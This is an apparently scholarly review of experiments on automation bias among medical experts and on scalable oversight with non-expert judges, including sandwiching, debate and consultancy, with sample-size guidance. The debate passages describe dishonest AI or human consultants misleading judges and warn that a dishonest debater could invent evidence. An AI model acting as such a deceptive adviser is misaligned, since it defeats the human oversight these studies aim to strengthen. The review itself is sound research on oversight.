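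*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared members of the public with professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals worked in national security, according to a summary of a talk by Logg that NSI published. They gave an algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, which hurt their accuracy. Giving advice less weight is justified only by skill at forecasting, which is not the same as experience. The study predates today's language models and didn't involve labelling, but it is a rare direct comparison between professionals and the public.

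Someone choosing between labels can't move partway towards the AI's answer, so the nearest equivalent to the weight of advice is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's label.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a figure that helps doctors decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

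The AI reduced participants' average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. The researchers also counted mistakes, which they defined as estimates on the wrong side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone joined the AI on the wrong side. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong joined it on the right side. By this measure, switching to the AI's side caused slightly more mistakes than it corrected, even though the average error fell.

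The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so it understates how often participants deferred to bad advice. The AI's estimate was further from the truth than the participant's own in 234 cases. If all 38 reversals were among these, participants deferred to the AI in about 16% of those cases.

Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment didn't include one.

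To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The average was 0.51, so participants ended up about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's. Time pressure raised it from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

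More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted people into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step, or about 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. However, the lowest band had only two people. Participants who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less.

Part of the link with experience could come from how the researchers measured reliance. Suppose someone first estimates 40%, ignores the AI's estimate of 60%, and then answers 30%. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but the adapted measure gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, because it treats any change as a response to the advice. If less experienced people are less consistent, they can seem to rely on the AI more even when they pay it no more attention.

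Lower reliance can also mean ignoring good advice, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. Overall, participants gave the AI more weight when its estimate was better than their own (0.74) than when it was worse (0.30). But the paper doesn't report these weights by experience, so we can't tell whether experienced participants mainly rejected bad advice or rejected more advice of both kinds.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

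Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions show more directly who accepts an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes one that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers gave them simulated suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

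| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the inexperienced one.

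How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the 30% error rate in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group would score about 62% overall and the very experienced group about 71%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and people responded to them the same way, the scores would be about 77% and 80%.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

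Each doctor received wrong advice about two patients. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both patients, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected the advice both times. If everyone else got one of the two right, accuracy on these patients was about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the other doctors.

The radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors whether the advice was right or wrong, but their accuracy depended about as much on the quality of the advice. It was about 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, compared with about 38 points lower for the other doctors. The radiologists also rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

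Like Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, this study had no comparison with people working alone, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from skill rather than reliance.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers at three levels of experience looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, on 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

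| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

The groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so a difference in skill doesn't easily explain why they responded so differently to the AI's mistakes. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that reliance itself falls with experience. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings. If the nine readers were split equally into three groups, each group had only three people, so one unusually trusting or sceptical reader could account for much of the difference.

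Experience does not always offer this protection, and in Levy and colleagues' small study of medical annotation, susceptibility did not clearly track skill.

### Do less experienced people gain more?

The skin lesion experiment in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) was closer to annotation. In it, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, assigned images to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with AI assistance. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 77% when the AI showed a probability for each diagnosis. It didn't improve when the AI showed only the probability that a lesion was malignant, or when it showed similar images with known diagnoses.

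Less experienced people gained more on average, but experience only weakly predicted how much any one person gained. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains.

The least experienced group changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, compared with 15% for experts. This could be because they disagreed with the AI more often, rather than because they were more willing to switch to its answer when they disagreed. For example, if the least experienced group disagreed with the AI on 50% of images and experts on 28%, and both switched half the time, they would change 25% and 14% of their diagnoses.

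There is better evidence of a difference by expertise in how people behaved when they were confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how long people took to answer. When experts disagreed with the AI's top choice, they changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they weren't. The AI raised experts' accuracy by 13 points when they were unsure, but didn't help when they were confident. The least experienced people tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when they had been confident in their own.

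In a further test with 155 people, the researchers altered some of the AI's output so that it favoured a wrong diagnosis. The median change went from a gain of 9.5 points with the normal output to a loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. People at every level of experience were vulnerable to the altered output.

Other studies have found larger gains among weaker readers, or losses among the best ones. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, AI raised accuracy from 75% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance, and radiologists with little experience improved the most. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without older cancer-detection software. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points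 more of the easier cancers, while the six strongest found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones, or about two fewer each.

The earlier model of assisted accuracy predicts that experts can lose accuracy in this way. But researchers who compare the strongest and weakest participants also have to allow for luck.

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with an average error of 10 points without AI and 9 with it. On one set of patients, without AI, one is unlucky and averages an error of 12, while the other is lucky and averages 8. Both then read the same patients with AI and average 9. Because of regression to the mean, the AI seems to have cut the unlucky radiologist's error by three points and raised the lucky one's by one, although it helps them equally.

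In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The researchers measured skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another, to avoid a spurious link between the two. When they used the same patients for both measures, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more than stronger ones. With separate patients, the link between skill and gain was no longer statistically significant.

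Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. The researchers combined these traits to predict each radiologist's gain. The group with the higher predicted gain reduced its error by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, and the group with the lower predicted gain reduced it by 0.09. Radiologists who did better without AI generally also did better with it.

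The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points. In the rare cases when its estimate was off by more than 80 points, it increased their errors by 17 points.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that weaker readers always benefit most, but it has limits. All the participants were radiologists, so their skills differed much less than those of a crowdworker and a radiologist would. Several of the findings were also rare, and when a radiologist correctly gives a low probability, the AI can improve that estimate only slightly. Skill seemed to predict the gain for three of the 15 findings, but these results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

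Reviews that combine several studies don't settle the question either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement from AI among junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior doctors with AI did worse than senior doctors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. That comparison doesn't show which group gained more from AI.

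Better resistance to wrong suggestions is therefore a more consistent pattern than smaller gains among experts.

### When does a pair beat the better partner?

People can improve with AI assistance and still do no better than the AI alone. Participants in Tschandl and colleagues' study reached 77% accuracy with assistance, which was about the AI's own accuracy.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human–AI pairs from 106 experiments with whichever partner did better alone. On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, the pairs beat people working alone by just under half a standard deviation. Where the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. An expert who is better than the AI can therefore form a stronger team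 with it than a novice does, even if the expert gains less from its help.

The type of participant made no significant difference on this measure either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to participant type and more to how well people and AI each perform alone. But the tasks differed along with the participants, so this result doesn't show how crowdworkers and doctors would respond to the same suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on how much better people do with AI than alone, so the true gains may be smaller than the published ones.

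Experts may also need time to learn when a particular AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, human–AI pairs outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did worse by 0.17, though neither result was clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

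If feedback on the AI's errors does help, that might partly explain why experience protects people so unevenly against wrong AI advice. A radiologist with 20 years' practice has learned to read X-rays, but not necessarily where a new AI tends to fail. Annotation projects can rarely give this feedback on new items, because they don't yet have the correct labels. They could give it on practice items that experts have already labelled without AI.

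## When are non-experts the right people to study?

Non-experts are the right people to study when they will do the judging in practice, as with a labelling tool built for crowdworkers. Researchers also choose non-experts for their lack of expertise, to learn how people might supervise AI systems that outperform them. In several such experiments, non-experts judged better after two opponents argued over the answer. Suggestions from a single AI have helped less, and mostly when the AI was right. It is uncertain how far these results hold for experts supervising an AI stronger than any expert.

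### Tools that non-experts will use

A company that builds labelling software for crowdworkers needs to know whether the software helps them. If IBM had meant its assistant for people like the 54 it tested, their lack of expertise would not have limited the result, and IBM would have learned less from a study of network engineers. The participants would still have to resemble the tool's future users in other ways, such as pay and experience with the tool.

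The participants in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) nearly matched the likely users. The 416 raters came from a pool of Prolific members who do AI-related tasks, and they judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. AI companies could hire the same people to do this work.

Other tools are for the general public. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to an AI. They often can't tell whether the result does what they meant. Professional programmers would be the wrong users to study here, although the study needs an expert to evaluate the finished product.

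### How the sandwich design works

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. A supervisor might have to judge a plan or a proof that they couldn't have produced. Researchers can't easily test oversight methods on a system stronger than every expert, because nobody could reliably say when the supervisor was wrong.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, known as sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which the AI is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from experts, who judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give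 only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check the advice.

The non-experts are in the position that Bowman and colleagues expect everyone to be in with more capable AI. Replacing them with experts would remove the gap that the experiment is about. Researchers can measure success by how much of that gap the AI's help closes:

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) ÷ (expert score − unassisted score)

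Assisted participants should also beat the AI alone, because anyone can match it by copying its answers.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using existing answer keys instead of experts. One set came from specialised exams, and the other was about short stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
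|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

The AI's help closed about 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. The 55% figure is rough because it relies on an earlier paper's estimate that a committee of specialists would score 90%.

The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each set of questions, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better than the rest without AI, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. Excluding them kept the sample non-expert, though dropping the best performers would be a serious fault in most studies. The researchers acknowledge that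 the exclusions also made it harder to observe cases in which the AI doesn't help.

That left four people per task. They also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a system beyond human ability could do.

### Did the participants catch the AI's mistakes?

People working with an AI can score higher than either they or the AI would alone, without spotting any of the AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the AI for more than one exchange. They suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest.

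A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others from four options scores 57%, as the participants did alone. Asked directly, the AI was also right 57% of the time. If the person copies it on every question they don't know, and it does as well on those as on the rest, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what participants scored with the AI. The AI probably did somewhat worse on the questions people found hard, so the strategy may not explain everything. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that participants reached. There they could ask the AI for a quotation and look it up in the text.

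This advantage shrinks as models improve, because people then know fewer things that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 Prolific participants questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the AI. This raised accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong.

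### When models overtook the experts

A sandwich experiment needs questions that experts can answer and others can't. Rein and colleagues published a well-known set, GPQA, in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web. When the questions appeared, GPT-4 scored 39%, between the two groups.

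Today's models score far higher. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* covers the 198 hardest questions, on which both of the experts who checked each one were right and most non-experts were wrong. The company has stopped testing new models on them because scores are near the maximum. On 1 September 2026 the best model had 95.45%, or 189 right answers. (Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* quotes the experts' 65% for these 198 questions, but that figure describes the full set.)

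A non-expert who copied all of this model's answers would get only nine questions wrong. One who caught all nine mistakes but wrongly overruled ten of the model's right answers would do worse. GPQA can still test whether people know when to accept a strong AI's answers, but it is a poor test of whether they can catch its mistakes.

Replacement datasets are hard to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 candidates and kept eight, often rejecting the others because models scored almost perfectly on them.

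### Can non-experts judge a debate?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable person decides which is right. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters to represent future AI systems. All 19 participants worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so a participant could be an expert on one story and a non-expert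 on the next.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. During a debate, they saw only about 3.5% of the story, in quotations that the software had verified. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage (78% accuracy, compared with 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers.

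Debates between AIs did better in a later experiment. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds people by referral. They kept the 21 whose answers agreed best with the others' and who explained their decisions well. These judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. They were carefully chosen and had weeks of practice, so an ordinary crowd sample might do worse.

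In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who lacked real knowledge of the subject rather than access to a story. They recruited 507 people on Prolific for experiments on little-known science and technology, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50% (51% before and 49% after).

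The 16-point rise is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so their final score wasn't clearly better than guessing. They had also started below half, so some of the rise could be regression to the mean. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

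### What can people add to a stronger AI?

People can be useful supervisors even if the AI is more accurate overall, as long as people and the AI make different mistakes. When the two together do better than either alone, researchers call this complementarity.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared more than 420 laypeople from Prolific with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The laypeople's majority answer was right 50% of the time, and the AI's answer was right 68.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 69.3%, which is about four more right answers out of 952 than the AI gave alone. The laypeople were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy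 to only about 78%.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which was about the AI's accuracy on its own. It rose by 17 points on the questions the AI got right and by five points on those it got wrong, though the five-point rise could be chance.

Shi and colleagues found more room for people to help. Groups of three scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%, and a perfect choice between them would have reached 78%. But when raters saw three suggestions from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 21%, compared with 37% without suggestions. On the questions it got right, their accuracy was seven points higher. The two differences nearly cancel out:

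0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded in the same way, its suggestions would raise the average score by about six points. The average could therefore make the suggestions look helpful even though people caught fewer mistakes, and catching mistakes is the supervisor's job. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81% and 85% with the two kinds of assistance tested.

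The researchers caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. Sonnet had web search when they measured its accuracy alone, but the assistant lacked it on some questions, so the assistant's suggestions may have been less accurate than Sonnet was in that test.

The kind of help the AI gives probably matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict, so that they could check the evidence but couldn't copy an answer.

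### How good is the analogy?

Bowman and colleagues compare a layperson facing a question that an expert can answer to an expert facing a system stronger than any expert. One difference is that the expert has more background knowledge. A chemist who can't follow an AI's new method for making a drug can still check many of the reactions in it, while a layperson may not understand the terms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have produced very different results, especially on GPQA. Laypeople's failures may therefore make oversight look harder than it would be for experts.

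However, somebody already knows the answers to the questions a layperson is given. The AI has probably learned from texts that contain those answers, and the layperson may be able to look them up, although searching helped GPQA's non-experts very little. An expert judging a discovery that no person has made cannot look up the answer.

Laypeople and experts may also differ in confidence. Laypeople have good reason to defer on a subject they know nothing about, while experts have firm views, which could be wrong about the problems their field hasn't solved. In the skin cancer experiment, AI didn't help experts when they were confident. Firm views don't reliably protect people from bad advice either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 fell from 66% to 53% when a single AI adviser argued against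 those beliefs. Recchia and colleagues add that even highly trained judges may assume that an AI is competent because they are being paid to evaluate it.

The ability to spot a false step is the hardest thing to imitate in these studies. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges hadn't read the stories, but they could reason as well as the debaters and lacked only information. They could also trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may also reason better than their judges, and that without verified evidence a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures caught most typos but missed most errors that required an understanding of the rules. Experts would catch more of those errors, but they could find a much stronger AI's mistakes just as hard to see.

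Defenders of these experiments can reply that there is no better option. Researchers need trusted answers to check whether supervisors are right, and they have none for most questions too hard for any expert. So they have to use questions with known answers and put the supervisor at a disadvantage, such as a lack of training, information or time.

This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't mean their results predict how well experts will supervise a much stronger AI. A method is more convincing if it works across gaps of different sizes, for example with laypeople, students and specialists working outside their own field. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether a method still works as questions get harder and models improve. If its benefit shrinks as the gap widens, it may be of little use to those experts.

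Experts could also divide the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks beyond any single expert. It uses partial judgements, in which an expert rules out an answer without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient might still be able to say that the heart isn't the cause. Laypeople couldn't replace specialists in a test of this method, because it depends on each person knowing one field well.

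### Matching the sample to the people who will judge

External validity, or how far a result holds elsewhere, depends here on who will judge the AI's output in practice.

| Who will judge the AI's output | Whom to study |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with a labelling tool | Crowdworkers with similar pay and screening |
| Members of the public, such as people who have an AI write software for them | Members of the public who might use the tool |
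| Doctors, lawyers or engineers | Members of that profession |
| Experts supervising an AI stronger than any expert | No exact match exists; non-experts scored against expert answers, and specialists outside their field |

Xu and colleagues' results apply fairly directly to an AI company that pays laypeople to check a model's answers, but a hospital whose doctors check the answers would need its own study.

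A study of non-experts counts as research on scalable oversight only if the AI is better at the task than they are. IBM's crowdworkers were more accurate on their own than either assistant's top choice, so their results can't show how people would cope with an AI that outperforms them.

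## How should a study test AI assistance with domain experts?

A study should give domain experts and crowdworkers the same items, and randomly assign the people in each group to work with or without AI. The researchers should deliberately make some of the AI's suggestions wrong. The study needs about 350 people, half of them experts, to detect a six-point difference between AI's effect on experts and its effect on crowdworkers. It needs far fewer if each person works both with and without AI.

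### The crossed design

Suppose a telephone company wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its network engineers sort fault reports into technical categories, and whether a study of crowdworkers would have given the same answer. The study needs four groups, because it crosses two kinds of people with two ways of working. These scores are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
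| Crowdworkers | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Engineers | 88% | 92% | 4 points |

The quantity of interest is the assistance effect for engineers minus the assistance effect for crowdworkers:

(92 − 88) − (80 − 70) = −6 points

Statisticians call this an interaction. If it were zero, the company could have relied on the crowdworkers' result.

Whether AI assistance helps engineers less than crowdworkers can depend on the scale. For example, if it lowers the error rate from 30% to 20% among crowdworkers and from 12% to 8% among engineers, it removes a third of the errors in both groups, but the crowdworkers improve by 10 percentage points and the engineers by only 4. A company that loses money on each error should care about the difference in percentage points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

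Random assignment makes the assisted and unassisted engineers comparable, but engineers may still differ from crowdworkers in age, pay and patience as well as expertise. To help separate the effect of expertise from these other differences, a study can also test both groups on material that needs no expertise, such as customer messages. If the two groups respond differently to the AI on fault reports but alike on customer messages, the most likely reason is the engineers' knowledge of networks. If they differ on both, the cause may be something else, such as how carefully they read.

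*AI Knows Best?* (2025) comes close to this design. With help from GPT-4, 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. The non-tutors followed the AI more consistently, which raised their accuracy. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions and so missed some of the possible gain in accuracy. But the wrong suggestions were GPT-4's own mistakes, so the researchers didn't control which items came with one.

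### Planting right and wrong suggestions

IBM's workers may have accepted wrong labels out of misplaced trust or because the messages were confusing. Researchers can separate the two explanations by preparing a right and a wrong suggestion for every item and randomly choosing which one each person sees. The wrong suggestions should imitate a real AI's mistakes, as they did in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, because people can reject an absurd label without thinking.

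The researchers also have to decide how many suggestions should be wrong. A high error rate, like the one in that experiment, gives plenty of data on undercorrection, but people who notice many mistakes may stop trusting the AI. At a lower rate of one in five, a person who labels 80 reports still sees 16 wrong suggestions.

Reporting the effect separately for right and wrong suggestions lets readers work out what to expect from an AI with a different accuracy a:

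effect = a × (effect where the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (effect where it is wrong)

If engineers gain six points where the AI is right and lose 15 where it is wrong, an AI with 80% accuracy would help them by 1.8 points and one with 95% accuracy by about five. This assumes they would treat both AIs the same way, but IBM's workers accepted more wrong labels from the better assistant. A study with enough money could test this assumption by varying the AI's error rate.

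Participants have to believe that the suggestions come from an AI, so the researchers should tell them the truth afterwards.

### How many people does it take?

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows why estimating an interaction, the difference between two effects, takes so many participants. Suppose N people are split into four equal groups, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. Each group's average then has a variance of 4σ²/N. The interaction combines four such averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 4σ/√N.

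The main effect is the effect of AI averaged over both kinds of people. It is estimated by comparing the half of the sample with AI to the half without it, so its standard error is only 2σ/√N. Halving that error takes four times as many people.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a study needs the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors. This gives

people needed for the main effect = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ effect)²

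people needed for the interaction = (2.8 × 4σ ÷ difference)²

In the IBM experiment, the scores of the unassisted workers had a standard deviation of ten points, or 0.10. With that spread, the formulas give:

| What the study should detect | People | Of whom experts |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 6 points | 87 | 44 |
| A difference of 6 points between the two effects | about 350 | 175 |
| A difference of 3 points between the two effects | about 1,400 | 700 |

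Testing for a difference between two effects, called an interaction, takes four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the sample must be four times larger again, or 16 times the original. Gelman considers an interaction of half the main effect a reasonable default.

IBM's experiment had 54 people. A crossed study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of six points.

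Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant effect. With 87 people and a true difference of three points, the chance of a significant result is about 10%. By Gelman's calculation, the significant estimates would average more than three times the true difference, or about ten points.

Underpowered studies are common in related research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined studies in which people rate the output of language systems. The most common design at a leading 2019 conference, in which three workers rated each of 100 items, was usually too weak to detect an effect smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

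The ten-point spread is a guess when the people and the material are new. Desmond and colleagues found a spread of only five points among workers who had assistance. If experts with assistance varied as little, the study would need about 220 people instead of 350. But engineers from different specialities might vary more than IBM's workers did, so the researchers should first run a pilot to measure the spread.

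### Getting by with fewer experts

The simplest way to save money is to recruit fewer experts and more crowdworkers, who cost less. A study with 105 experts and 500 crowdworkers is as precise as one with 175 of each. Matching that precision takes at least 87 experts no matter how many crowdworkers take part, because adding crowdworkers doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the experts' gain.

A larger saving comes from having each person work both with and without AI. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that lasting differences in skill then drop out, because the study compares each person with themselves. If everyone labels a full set of items each way, the number of people needed is multiplied by

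(1 − ρ) ÷ 2

where ρ is the correlation between people's scores with and without AI. With a correlation of 0.5, the study needs about 87 people instead of 350, and only 44 of them have to be experts.

This design assumes that working in one condition doesn't affect how people later work in the other. If it does, the results can be hard to interpret. In *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025), experts annotated records without AI and then, at least 24 hours later, annotated the same records with it. Their accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3% and they saved about a minute per case, but some or all of this improvement could have come from seeing the records a second time.

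Half of the participants should therefore start with AI and half without, and nobody should label the same report twice. Even then, people who start with AI may learn what the categories mean from its suggestions and do better alone afterwards. Crowdworkers have more to learn than engineers, so this could shrink their measured gain from AI more and distort the comparison between crowdworkers and engineers. The researchers can check for this by analysing only the first half of each person's work, which compares separate groups with and without AI but is less precise.

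A more cautious option is to have everyone label some items without AI before the random assignment, then adjust for their scores on those items. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the early and later scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about 180 people instead of 350. The reduction is smaller, but the AI can't affect the early scores because nobody has seen its suggestions yet.

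Giving each person more items helps less than one might expect. Someone with a true accuracy of 72% who labels 79 messages, as IBM's workers did, will vary by about five points from one set to the next by luck alone:

√(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 79) ≈ 0.05

Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this luck accounts for only about a quarter of the variance behind the ten-point spread. The rest comes from lasting differences between people, which more items can't reduce. If each person works both with and without AI assistance, those differences cancel out and luck makes up more of the remaining noise, so extra items help more.

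A study can't make up for having few annotators by having each one label more. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and varied only the number of annotators, from three to 75. Studies with few annotators were much less likely to detect an effect.

### Allowing for differences between items

Items vary as well as people. A suggestion may help a lot with one fault report and not at all with the next. If researchers average over the items and ignore this, they will too often report effects that disappear with a different set of reports. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which estimates the two kinds of variation separately:

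score on one item = overall average + effect of AI + person's skill + item's difficulty + person's own response to AI + item's own response to AI + chance

For the crossed study, the model also needs terms for expertise and for the interaction between expertise and AI assistance. It uses every label, even if people labelled different items. It assumes that the people and items resemble random draws from larger pools, and that a chance error on one item doesn't affect the next.

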